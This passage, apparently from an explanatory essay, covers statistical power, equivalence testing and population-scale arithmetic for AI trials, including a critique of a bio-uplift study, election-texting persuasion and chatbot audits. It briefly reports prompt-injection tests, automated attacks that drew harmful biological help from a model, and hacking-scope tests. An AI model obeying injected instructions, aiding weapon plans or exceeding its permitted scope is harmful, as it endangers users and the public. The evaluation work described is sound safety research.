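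Even with thousands of participants, a statistically significant result can exaggerate the effect or have the wrong sign if the true effect is small enough. Gelman and Carlin discuss a study of 2,972 people which reported that the most attractive parents had girls 56% of the time, compared with 48% for everyone else (p = 0.015). Most known influences on the sex ratio change it by no more than about one percentage point. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from a study of this size would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

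Exaggerated results also mislead people planning later trials. Someone who reads that an AI had an effect of 0.48 SD would calculate that 68 people per arm are enough. If the true effect is 0.1 SD, a trial of that size has about a 9% chance of detecting it.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a reply to Gelman and Carlin, argues that these error rates don't help researchers design studies properly or interpret results. It recommends testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum size. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, quotes Gelman as seeing mainly "rhetorical value" in the calculations.

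The critics' objection is reasonable when the calculation is used to judge a finished trial, because anyone who dislikes the result can assume a tiny true effect and make the trial look unreliable. Used before a trial, though, it corrects the common belief that a small study can do no harm. The exaggeration comes from paying attention only to significant results, so researchers can avoid much of it by publishing every estimate with its confidence interval.

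### When even a million people are too few

Advertising is the extreme case. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analyzed 25 experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, which had spent $2.8 million on the ads. For a typical retailer, the campaign cost 14 cents per person. Customers spent an average of $7 during the campaign, but the SD was $75, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot.

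If half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, a campaign that costs 14 cents per person needs to raise sales by 28 cents per person to pay for itself and by 35 cents to earn a 25% return. An increase of 35 cents is an effect size (d) of 0.0047. By the sample-size formula, a trial would need 720,000 people per arm just to detect that the advertisements had any effect.

It is harder to measure whether a campaign was worth the money, which is what an advertiser wants to know. The difference between breaking even and earning 25% is only 7 cents per person, a fifth of the total effect, so telling the two apart takes 25 times as many people, or 36 million in total. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for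 the return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

Lewis and Rao show that an experiment is better than comparing millions of people who happened to see an advertisement with millions who did not. The two groups may already differ in how likely they are to buy, and more data does not remove that difference. In one of their examples, an advertisement pays for itself if it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy. If the people who saw it were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, that gap would be 600 times as large as the advertisement's effect.

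Spending more on each person helped more. One retailer spent 11 cents per person in its first experiment and 39 cents in its second, and the standard error of the estimated return fell from 57 to 15 percentage points. But the second experiment measured the return on a more intensive campaign, which may differ from the return on the cheaper one.

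## Reading a result that is not statistically significant

A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that there is no difference, though people often read it that way. A result is not significant whenever its confidence interval includes zero, and the same interval may include effects large enough to matter. If the AI in the drinks-tax trial really shifts opinion by 5 points, about half of such trials will still find no significant difference. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of debate about statistical inference, describes this misreading as a mismatch between claim and method, because a test of whether an effect is exactly zero cannot show that it is negligible.

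Mistaking a non-significant result for evidence of no effect does more harm in safety work, where the question is often whether researchers can rule out a danger. When a weak trial misses the benefit of a tutoring chatbot, some students go without a useful tool until a better trial is run. But if the trial misses a model's ability to help people make weapons, the developer may release the model and be unable to recall the copies people have downloaded.

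### Ten people per group

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small uplift trial that the company ran before releasing Beam, a model that anyone can download. Twenty people with no scientific background had five hours to write a plan for recreating the influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, without knowing which model they had. Nobody did laboratory work. An expert scored each plan against 14 weighted criteria.

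The average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. The averages imply that the other person who scored above zero with Kimi K3 got about 10, and the one with Beam got about 4. Reflection AI acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant, but concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

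The trial can't support that conclusion, because no group used only the internet. If both models had helped people equally, the difference between them would have been zero, however much they helped. Similarly, the AI and the coached debaters tied, although both changed people's minds.

The trial was also too small to show much about the difference between the two models. Ten people per group give 80% power only for differences of about 1.3 SD or more, according to the sample-size formula adjusted for such small groups. That is larger than any effect in the persuasion trials. If one model improved plans by 0.5 SD more than the other, a trial of this size would miss the difference about four times in five.

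The scores varied so much that even the direction of the result could easily be luck. Randomly splitting these 20 scores into two groups of ten would produce a difference in averages of at least 6.2 points about 47% of the time.

Reflection AI correctly treats the score of 56 as an outlier that makes the averages unreliable, but it may be the most important result in the trial for a safety assessment, because the danger comes from the few novices who get furthest rather than the average one. One person in ten scoring this high is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. That person may have been unusually capable, or Kimi K3 may have helped a great deal. Researchers would need a much larger trial, with a group that had no AI, to find out which.

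### What else Reflection AI relied on

Reflection AI acknowledges most of these weaknesses. It says the trial had few participants, covered one pathogen and did not test the plans in a laboratory, and it treats the result as one piece of evidence among several. Its overall rating of Beam's biological risk, "Limited", means that the model adds no material risk compared with similar open models. Kimi K3 is a sensible comparison for that question because anyone can already get it.

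The other evidence comes mainly from tests of the model alone. Among 13 open models, Beam ranked between first and eighth on four written biology tests, and eleventh on both tasks that required using software to work with DNA sequences. It refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, the second-highest rate. An outside company's automated attacks got harmful biological help from it in fewer than half of the scenarios tried.

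This is reasonable evidence that Beam is not far more dangerous than its competitors, but it doesn't show that any of these models is harmless. Beam scored highest, at 61%, on a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, and all 13 models scored above 31%, which is better than the median expert. Refusals also offer less protection in an open model, because users can retrain it. If developers compare each new model only with those already available, the risk can grow with every release even if no single release adds a material amount.

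### Ruling out an effect that matters

Researchers do better to set the smallest effect of interest before the trial. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example for dangerous tasks. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), a study of translation quality, used 3 points on a 100-point scale because that was about 0.2 SD and smaller than the usual disagreement between raters. Those reasons are sensible when the concern is measurement, but for a dangerous capability, the choice should depend on how many more people could do harm.

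After the trial, researchers compare the confidence interval with that effect. If only an increase is dangerous, there are four main possibilities:

| The interval includes zero | The upper end is below the smallest effect of interest | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Any increase is too small to matter |
| Yes | No | Inconclusive |
| No, it is all above zero | Yes | AI has an effect, but too small to matter |
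| No, it is all above zero | No | AI has an effect, which may be large enough to matter |

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the interval for the success rate with AI ran from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without it. The trial therefore ruled out a fivefold increase, but it was inconclusive if the smallest effect of interest is a doubling. Expressed as a difference, the interval runs from about −10 to 7 percentage points, so the trial also ruled out METR's example of an important uplift, 15 points. Someone who chose the threshold after seeing the interval could conclude either that the trial ruled out an important effect or that it was inconclusive.

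An equivalence test makes this comparison formal. Researchers start by assuming that the effect is at least as large as the smallest effect of interest, rather than that there is no effect, as in an ordinary test. They then need evidence that the effect is smaller. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, with the smallest effect of interest in each direction as the limits. A result passes both tests exactly when its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail. If only an increase would be dangerous, researchers need only the test against the upper limit.

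Even if the drinks-tax trial, with 200 people in each group, had measured a difference of exactly zero, it would have failed an equivalence test with limits of 3 points, because its 90% interval would have run from −4.1 to 4.1 points. The larger experiment on labeling chatbots as AI would pass that test, since its 90% interval was −2.0 to 2.1 points.

Researchers who did not set a limit beforehand can still report the smallest limit beyond which their data rule out an effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this for several results about AI judges. For one effect, estimated at −0.09 SD, it rules out a true effect larger than 0.17 SD in either direction. It calls these limits exclusion bounds rather than proof of equivalence, and treats a result with a bound of 0.43 SD as inconclusive.

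These tests need larger trials than Reflection AI's. If Beam and Kimi K3 are equally helpful, a trial with about 50 people per group has an 80% chance of ruling out an advantage for Beam of 0.5 SD or more. Raising that chance to 95%, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, takes about 87 people per group. Both figures assume less lopsided scores than those in the Beam trial.

### When nothing happens

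Sometimes the event that researchers are worried about never occurs. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Finding no cases among 100 people is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. To show that a rate is below 1 in 1,000, researchers need to find no cases among about 3,000 people.

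The Beam report has a good example in its tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the AI reads, such as an email. With a protective instruction in place, none of 560 attacks in one set of tests succeeded, which gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the attack success rate. Reflection AI rightly warns that 0% in these tests does not mean a failure rate of zero. Even the 0.5% bound applies only to one fixed form of attack and assumes the 560 attempts were independent, although many shared the same tasks.

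With very small numbers the approximation is too high, and researchers should solve the equation exactly. In another test, Beam stayed within its permitted scope in all five attempts at a hacking exercise, but its true violation rate could still be as high as 45%. In the uplift trial, nobody with Beam scored more than about 4, but up to 26% of similar people might still score higher.

### Combining several weak results

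Researchers who measure several related outcomes in a trial can combine them in a Bayesian model, as Hong and colleagues did with their five laboratory tasks. The model can estimate the probability that an effect exceeds any chosen threshold, which is often what a decision-maker wants to know. Hong and colleagues estimated a 78% probability that AI increased the success rate on the core sequence by any amount, and an 86% probability that it would increase the success rate on a typical task of this kind.

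They did not report the probability that AI at least doubled the success rate, but their published intervals allow a rough estimate. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that probability is about 7% for the core sequence and 13% for a typical task. A reader told only that there was "no significant difference" would not learn this. A 7% chance might be acceptable for a cheating tool but not for a weapon.

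These probabilities depend on the model's starting assumptions and on how similar the tasks are. Strong results on a cell-growing task, for example, raise the estimate for a virus-production task, even though AI might help with only one of them. Researchers should fix the model and the threshold before the trial, and show how the probabilities change under other reasonable assumptions.

### Testing whether a model exceeds a threshold

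Gupta and colleagues published their framework for judging weapon plans in July 2026. Its threshold is a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scale for both new and revised plans. Such a gain on a single measure of plan quality is enough to exceed the threshold, but the significance test uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons.

The size requirement is an improvement because it prevents a very large trial from raising an alarm over a trivial gain. But the framework tests only for danger, so a model can stay below the threshold because the trial was small. In biology, the comparison for new plans was between 49 people with the model and 90 without it. With a correction for 20 comparisons, for example, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 0.7 SD or larger. The same problem affects the retest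 after the developers added safeguards. Without a direct comparison of the two versions, a result below the threshold could mean that the model became safer or that the retest missed an effect by chance.

A trial can also easily fail the rule on any single measure. If the true gain were exactly 10% of the scale for both new and revised plans, each estimate would fall below 10% in about half of trials. Both estimates would reach 10% in only a quarter to a half of trials, even before the significance test is applied.

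Gupta and colleagues require both kinds of gain to make sure the uplift is real. This is hard to justify when the two kinds represent different dangers. The model seemed to improve the operational side of chemical attack plans that people had already written, but that could not count as material uplift on its own, even though someone who already has a plan only needs help revising it.

A supplementary criterion is whether plans written with AI are reliable enough to be dangerous, with thresholds based on past attacks. About 55% of known chemical plots led to the use of an agent, so the experts' average estimate of a plan's chance of delivering the weapon had to reach 55% for the plans to count as dangerous. Their estimate was 11%, below the threshold. But past plots don't show how much risk is acceptable, and an 11% chance would be alarming if many more people could attempt an attack.

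The framework would be more informative if it kept the 10% threshold and also reported whether the upper end of each confidence interval fell below it. Readers could then distinguish a model that probably gives little help from one that the trial could not assess.

### Who has to prove what

If developers may release a model unless a trial finds statistically significant uplift, they have a reason to run small, inexpensive trials, which are more likely to miss a real effect. Suppose that AI improves novices' plans by 0.5 SD. A trial with 63 people per group would miss this improvement 20% of the time, and a trial with ten per group would miss it about 80% of the time.

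A stricter standard of significance makes this worse. Kelly and colleagues recommend a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. A trial planned for 80% power at the usual threshold of 0.05 has only about 50% power at 0.005, and needs 70% more participants to get back to 80%. Vaccaro and colleagues, who worry more about missed dangers, warn that strict corrections for multiple comparisons, such as Bonferroni, can hide real risks. The two positions are compatible if the stricter standard applies only to claims that AI has an effect, and nobody treats a result that fails to meet it as evidence of safety.

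The alternative is to make developers demonstrate safety. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes this for open models, which would be released more or less openly depending on their demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular case. The main objection is that the necessary trials may be impractical. If 6.6% of novices complete a laboratory project without AI, as in Active Site's trial, and AI makes no difference, then showing that AI adds less than another 6.6 percentage points would take about 350 people for 80% power and 610 for 95%. At Active Site's cost of about $12,000 per participant, the trial would cost about $4 million or $7 million, and newer models would come out before it ended. If AI helps slightly, the trial has to be larger. Even then, it would test only a harmless substitute for the dangerous task.

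Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from a model's scores on cheaper tests and saving human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. Researchers would first need human trials to learn how those scores relate to uplift, and each expensive trial adds data on only a few models. Romero-Severson and colleagues question whether a verdict is needed, arguing that regulators and designers do not currently use uplift studies for a single go or no-go decision. But releasing a model's weights is a go or no-go decision, whatever evidence the developer uses.

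The two sides disagree mainly about inconclusive trials, in which the interval includes both zero and an effect that would matter. Developers can decide before the trial how to respond to such a result, and their decision should depend on whether they can reverse the release. A company that runs the model on its own servers can limit access, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if a later trial finds a danger. Once a company publishes the weights, it can do none of these things, so it has a stronger reason to wait for a trial that rules out the danger before publishing.

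## Working out what a small effect means for a whole population

A trial gives the average effect on the people who took part. To estimate what the same AI would do to a whole population, researchers start with the number of people it reaches. They multiply that by the share who engage with it, the effect on each person who does, and the share of the effect that lasts until it matters. Then they subtract whatever pushes people the other way:

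$$\text{total} = \text{reached} \times \text{share who engage} \times \text{effect per person} \times \text{share that lasts} - \text{opposing influence}$$

The total effect is very small for AI that texts voters on behalf of a campaign, mainly because few people reply. It could be much larger for the chatbots that people already use every day, but the inputs to that estimate are less certain.

### From texts to votes

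During the 2026 US midterms, some campaigns used AI agents to hold text conversations with voters. The campaigns gave the AI speeches, press releases and policy positions, and it answered anyone who replied to the first text. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one firm, Vector Political, sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations.

The firm's figures don't show how many of those people changed their vote, but the American election trial gives a rough guide. David Rand, one of its researchers, says in AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about one person in 25 switched to the AI's candidate and that a third of the persuasive effect remained after a month.

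| Factor | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 3,000,000 | The firm's count |
| Texts that led to a conversation | 1.2% | The firm's count |
| People who changed their voting intention | 1 in 25 | Paid trial |
| Changes that lasted | 1 in 3 | Paid trial |
| Opposing influence | None | Assumption |

$$35{,}000 \times \frac{1}{25} \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 470$$

So about 470 people would have changed their minds for good, or 0.016% of the texts sent.

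The two inputs from the trial could be too high or too low. The rate of one in 25 applies to people who did not already support the candidate, so 470 is right only if the campaigns texted no supporters. If the people who replied resembled the trial's participants, the total would be about 250 at the rate for Kamala Harris and about 160 at the rate for Donald Trump. Rand also told AFP that voting intentions are not the same as votes. But the effect of a conversation in the last days of a campaign has little time to fade, and without any fading the total would be 1,400. It could be higher still in a local race, where voters know little about the candidates. At the Canadian and Polish rate of one in ten, 3,500 people would change their intention.

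Other campaigns had similar engagement. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and had conversations with about 400 people, or 1.7%. Before Wisconsin's April 2026 supreme court election, a group supporting the liberal candidate texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters, and just over 10,000 (about 0.9%) responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Some of those responses may have been a single word.

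Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, gave a higher reply rate of 5 to 10% in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), but only 10 to 20% of those people exchanged ten or more texts. That means 0.5 to 2% of recipients exchanged that many. Santalucia told CBS News that 10 to 20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, so a few recipients may be exposed to more persuasion than the trial's participants, who typically chatted for six minutes.

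The calculation also leaves out any harm done by the other 2,965,000 texts. A Cleveland woman who gets up to five political texts a day told KERA News that they make her "super, super annoyed". If one in 6,300 recipients who never replied turned against the candidate out of annoyance, the gain of 470 would disappear. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people who imagined a campaign trying to persuade them were more inclined to avoid it in future, though avoiding a campaign is very different from voting against it.

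### How close the election has to be

Someone who switches from one leading candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes. In a state with 3 million voters, the same trial figures give these results:

| Voters texted | Share who have a conversation | Lasting switches | Margin they would cancel (votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 1.2% | 240 | 480 |
| 3 million | 1.2% | 480 | 960 |
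| 3 million | 10% | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 million | 40% | 16,000 | 32,000 |

At 2026 engagement rates, a campaign that texted every voter could cancel a margin of 960 votes, or 0.03 percentage points. Margins that small are rare, but George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. To overturn a lead of one percentage point, a campaign would need nearly 40% of the electorate to talk to its chatbot.

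More persuasive models would change these totals less than higher engagement would. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared AI models from 2025 with campaign videos in survey experiments. Conversations with the AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the AI's effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement tested in an earlier study. Making an AI 50% more persuasive would raise every total in the table by 50%, while raising engagement from 1.2% to 10% would multiply the totals by about eight.

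The table assumes that only one side uses AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns now send billions of texts in each election cycle. If AI agents handled the replies to a billion of them, the same arithmetic would give about 160,000 lasting changes, but most of these could cancel out if both parties had equally good agents. For example, if one party had 35,000 conversations and the other 25,000, the net gain would be about 130 people. Experts told KERA News that Republicans have been adopting the technology faster, so the sides may not be evenly matched.

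Opposing influence can also come from sources other than chatbots. Vargiu and Nai point out that voters in a real campaign hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested giving people a general warning before they talked to a persuasive AI, and found that it offered some protection. Opponents and journalists can give such warnings with little effort or expense.

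### Evidence from real campaigns

Survey experiments often find that campaign messages work, but field experiments in real campaigns usually don't. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In these experiments, campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters, and researchers compared them with voters who weren't contacted. The best estimate of the average effect of contact on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero.

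Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions. Contact could persuade people when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. It could also persuade people long before election day, but that effect faded. These experiments tested ordinary campaigning rather than AI, so they don't prove that chatbots will fail, but they make it risky to assume that an effect in a paid survey will carry over to an election. An average near zero also can't rule out an effect as small as 0.016%, which could still matter in a race like Florida's.

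Targeting might help AI agents too. A research brief by Kalla and Broockman describes how Working America, a canvassing organization, ran early field experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state, targeting those voters produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. If AI texting gained as much from the same approach, 35,000 conversations would yield almost 2,000 additional votes. An AI agent can hold thousands of conversations in a day, so a campaign could run such experiments quickly if enough people reply.

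Texts may do more to get people to register or vote than to change their minds. In *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*, Sweeney and Visnaw tested sending inactive voters a single ordinary text. In Ohio, 5% of those who received the text updated their registration, compared with 4% of those who didn't receive it. An effect of one percentage point on 3 million people would be 30,000 updated registrations, over sixty times the 470 from the persuasion calculation, because the text doesn't require a conversation first. This is only an illustration, since few campaigns could find 3 million inactive voters and not everyone who registers votes.

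AI conversations might also encourage supporters to vote. In the American trial, Lin and colleagues asked people to rate their likelihood of voting from 0 to 100. Supporters of each candidate gave ratings about 2 points higher after talking to an AI arguing for their candidate than after talking to one arguing for the opponent. Among those who had not already said they were certain to vote, the difference was 4 to 5 points. Again, these ratings reflect what paid participants said they intended to do.

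No randomized field trial of AI texting from the 2026 midterms seems to have been published yet. The election results can't replace a trial. The candidate the Wisconsin group supported won easily, but she might have won without the texts.

Such a trial would be almost impossible if researchers compared people who got a text with people who didn't. In an evenly divided electorate, detecting a difference of 0.016 percentage points with 80% power would take about 160 million people per group, roughly as many as voted in the 2024 presidential election. Researchers would do better to wait until people replied, then randomly assign them to the campaign's agent or to one that only gave neutral voting information. Among people who reply, the expected lasting effect is 1.3 percentage points, so the trial would need about 22,000 people per group. Asking them for their preferences at the start of the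 conversation would reduce that number considerably.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that chatbots could persuade voters for $48 to $74 each, compared with $100 for advertising. They began with survey experiments in which a chatbot and a campaign video were about equally persuasive. In the first one, both raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points about a month later. The researchers then priced several ways of getting people to watch or chat:

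| Method | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, recruiting through Meta ads | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta ads plus a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, recruiting on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The comparison depends almost entirely on the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive outside a survey, and the median answer was 14%. They used the lowest answer, 1%, for the ads but assumed the chatbots would keep 100% of their effect. With the experts' median, ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than chatbots. If the chatbots also kept only 14%, they would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

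A hundredfold difference in treatment is hard to justify, though some difference is reasonable because someone who types replies to a chatbot must be paying attention, while someone with an ad on the screen can look away. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favor chatbots, and found that people recruited on Prolific were more willing to engage than those who came through Meta. Hedrih (2026) adds in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that participants may have trusted the AI more because they knew it was part of a scientific study.

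The calculation also counts each person who changed their mind about a policy as a vote. If it instead used the 1.3 lasting changes in voting intention per 100 conversations from the texting example, the chatbots would cost about $180 to $280 per vote.

The evidence on scale is more convincing. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages, which is close to the rate for campaign texts. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. At the prices they paid, this would cost about $4 million, which a presidential campaign could easily afford. Its problem would be getting people to respond, since nearly 99% ignored the ad even though it offered money.

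### Whether small effects add up

Researchers in medicine and psychology have argued for decades about when a small effect matters. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), showed that many people at low risk can produce at least as many cases of a disease as a few people at high risk. For example, women under 30 each had a low risk of having a baby with Down syndrome, but they had so many babies that they accounted for half of the cases.

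The same logic applies to a small change in everyone's mood. Suppose that 5% of people are lonely enough to need help, and that AI makes everyone 0.05 SD lonelier. If loneliness follows a bell curve, the share who need help rises to about 5.5%, or 5,400 more people per million. No user would notice a change of 0.05 SD, and most of the trials described earlier could not have detected it.

The psychologist Robert Abelson made a similar argument about repetition in *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (1985). Batting skill explains only about a third of 1% of the variation in the outcome of a baseball player's single turn at bat. But over a season with thousands of turns at bat, skill makes a large difference to a team's results. Funder and Ozer apply this to psychology, arguing that a correlation as low as 0.05 can have important consequences in the fairly short run.

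*Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) used the argument from scale to defend a very small result. The researchers, from Facebook and Cornell, changed which posts 689,003 Facebook users saw for a week. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own. The effects were between 0.001 and 0.02 SD, but the researchers calculated that even 0.001 SD would correspond to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. That may be correct as a count of words, but it doesn't show that anyone felt noticeably worse, and many unnoticeable changes don't by themselves add up to a harm.

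Anvari, Kievit and colleagues (2023) reply to this kind of reasoning in *Not All Effects Are Indispensable*, arguing that researchers have to show that small effects accumulate, because other processes can cancel or weaken them. Baseball is a favorable example because a hit stays on the scoreboard and the player brings the same skill to every turn at bat, whereas opinions often drift back after they change.

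Fading puts a limit on accumulation. Suppose that someone talks to a persuasive AI every month, that each conversation moves them 5 points, and that a third of any change remains a month later. Their total shift just after a conversation can never exceed

$$5 + \frac{5}{3} + \frac{5}{9} + \dots = \frac{5}{1 - 1/3} = 7.5 \text{ points}$$

If nothing faded, twelve conversations would move them 60 points. A trial with one conversation can't distinguish between these cases, so anyone who claims that effects build up over a year needs a trial that repeats the exposure.

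### What the multiplication leaves out

The 7.5-point limit assumes that the twelfth conversation is as persuasive as the first, but people may get used to the AI and stop listening. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told KERA News that political texts worked until campaigns overused them. AI texting was still new to many voters in 2026, and engagement could fall below 1% as AI texting becomes common.

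Repetition can also strengthen an effect. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports that several exposures to similarly biased content produced increasingly large shifts in opinions and voting preferences. The experiments simulated online services, including Twitter and Amazon's Alexa, so they don't show what would happen over months of ordinary use.

People also influence one another. In 2010, Facebook showed some of its American users a message about voting that included pictures of friends who had voted. *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) estimated that the message led 60,000 people to vote directly and another 280,000 through their friends. If AI persuasion spread at the same rate, the 470 people in the texting example would become about 2,700. But nobody has shown that it does, and friends can also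 talk someone back into their original view. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) recreates the Facebook experiment with AI agents in place of people. Such a simulation can suggest ideas for a trial, but it can't measure how far persuasion spreads among real voters.

A more serious omission is that one model may push millions of people in the same direction. In an October 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, 8% of US adults said they had used chatbots for information about that year's elections, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*. That is about 21 million people, or 600 times the number who talked to Vector's agents. Suppose chatbots change the vote of one in every 1,000 of them, or 21,000 people. If each change is equally likely to favor either party, the typical net gain for one side is only about 145 votes, compared with 21,000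 if all the changes favor the same party.

Two audits suggest that ChatGPT's slant partly follows the user. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that 160 people in five states with close Senate races asked ChatGPT the same questions from their own accounts shortly before the midterms. ChatGPT's answers leaned 0.10 SD further toward the user's own party when it could draw on its memory of past conversations. Across an electorate, much of this effect would cancel out in the vote count, though it might push the two parties' supporters further apart. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

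After the election, the researchers repeated the audit with the questions in the past tense. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that this time ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, and most of the candidates it named were Democrats. A consistent lean like this would not cancel out across voters. But these answers came too late to affect the result, and both audits measured the answers rather than their effect on voters.

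ChatGPT gave recommendations far more readily in longer conversations. Asharq Al-Awsat also described a Yale study of about 2,500 chatbot users before the midterms, in which 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. Many of these recommendations may have been for candidates the users would have chosen anyway.

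Shared factual errors can also affect many people. Researchers quoted in NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) tested seven chatbots and found that 5.9% of answers about how to vote contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district later than the real ones. Anthropic responded that some of the tests may have bypassed Claude's safeguards, but the researchers said that answers from the ordinary website were comparable. If everyone in a district gets the same wrong date, the error could keep many people there from voting, though it would change who wins only if it affected one side's supporters more.

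Candidates have also started to influence what chatbots tell voters. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a candidate for a transit board near Denver who found that chatbots did not recognize his election. He got himself and his opponents listed on the election website Ballotpedia so that chatbots would have information about it. A change to one widely used source can reach everyone who asks a chatbot about an election, without the campaign texting anyone.

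### Rare crises among many users

A few people can be seriously harmed even when the average effect is near zero. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

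The figures are prevalence estimates, though they are often quoted as measures of harm. They count people who showed signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT, including those who were already in crisis and those it helped. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to know how many of the same people would have been in crisis without it.

If ChatGPT made matters worse for one in 100 of the 1.2 million people and better for two in 100, it would harm 12,000 people and help 24,000. The average effect would be positive, but the harm to the 12,000 would still matter. A trial with 2,000 ordinary users would include only about three people with signs of suicidal planning in a given week, so it would almost certainly miss both effects.

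The company that runs the chatbot is better placed to measure them. It could randomly give some users a new safeguard and compare how often signs of a crisis appear in each group. If 0.15% of users show such signs without the safeguard, detecting a one-tenth reduction would take about a million users per group, a small fraction of ChatGPT's audience. But the safeguard might change only what people tell the chatbot, so the company would also need evidence of what happens to them afterwards.

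### Why uplift scales differently

The population calculation for dangerous tasks depends on the number of people who try, because someone who never attempts to make a weapon can't succeed at it:

$$\text{additional successes} = \text{people who try} \times (\text{success rate with AI} - \text{success rate without AI})$$

A small average improvement can greatly raise the success rate on a very hard task. Suppose novices' ability follows a bell curve, and only those at least 3 SD above the average can complete a dangerous project. About 13 in 10,000 would succeed without AI. If AI improves everyone's ability by 0.2 SD, about 26 in 10,000 succeed, almost twice as many. For a task that half of novices can already do, the same improvement raises the success rate only from 50% to 58%.

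If 100 people tried the harder task each year, there would be about one additional success every eight years. If 10,000 tried, there would be about 12 a year. Neither total is reassuring, because one success could kill many people. Unlike a change of opinion, the damage would not fade within a few months.

Sometimes AI helps people without getting any of them past the threshold for success. If it raises the average score for a plan from 20 to 40 out of 100 but a workable plan needs 90, it may not lead to any more workable plans.

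AI could also increase the danger by encouraging more people to try. If it doubled the number of attempts without making anyone more capable, it would still double the number of successes. Uplift trials can't detect this, because researchers ask everyone in both groups to attempt the task. Estimates of how many people would try have to come from other evidence, such as criminal investigations and records of past plots.
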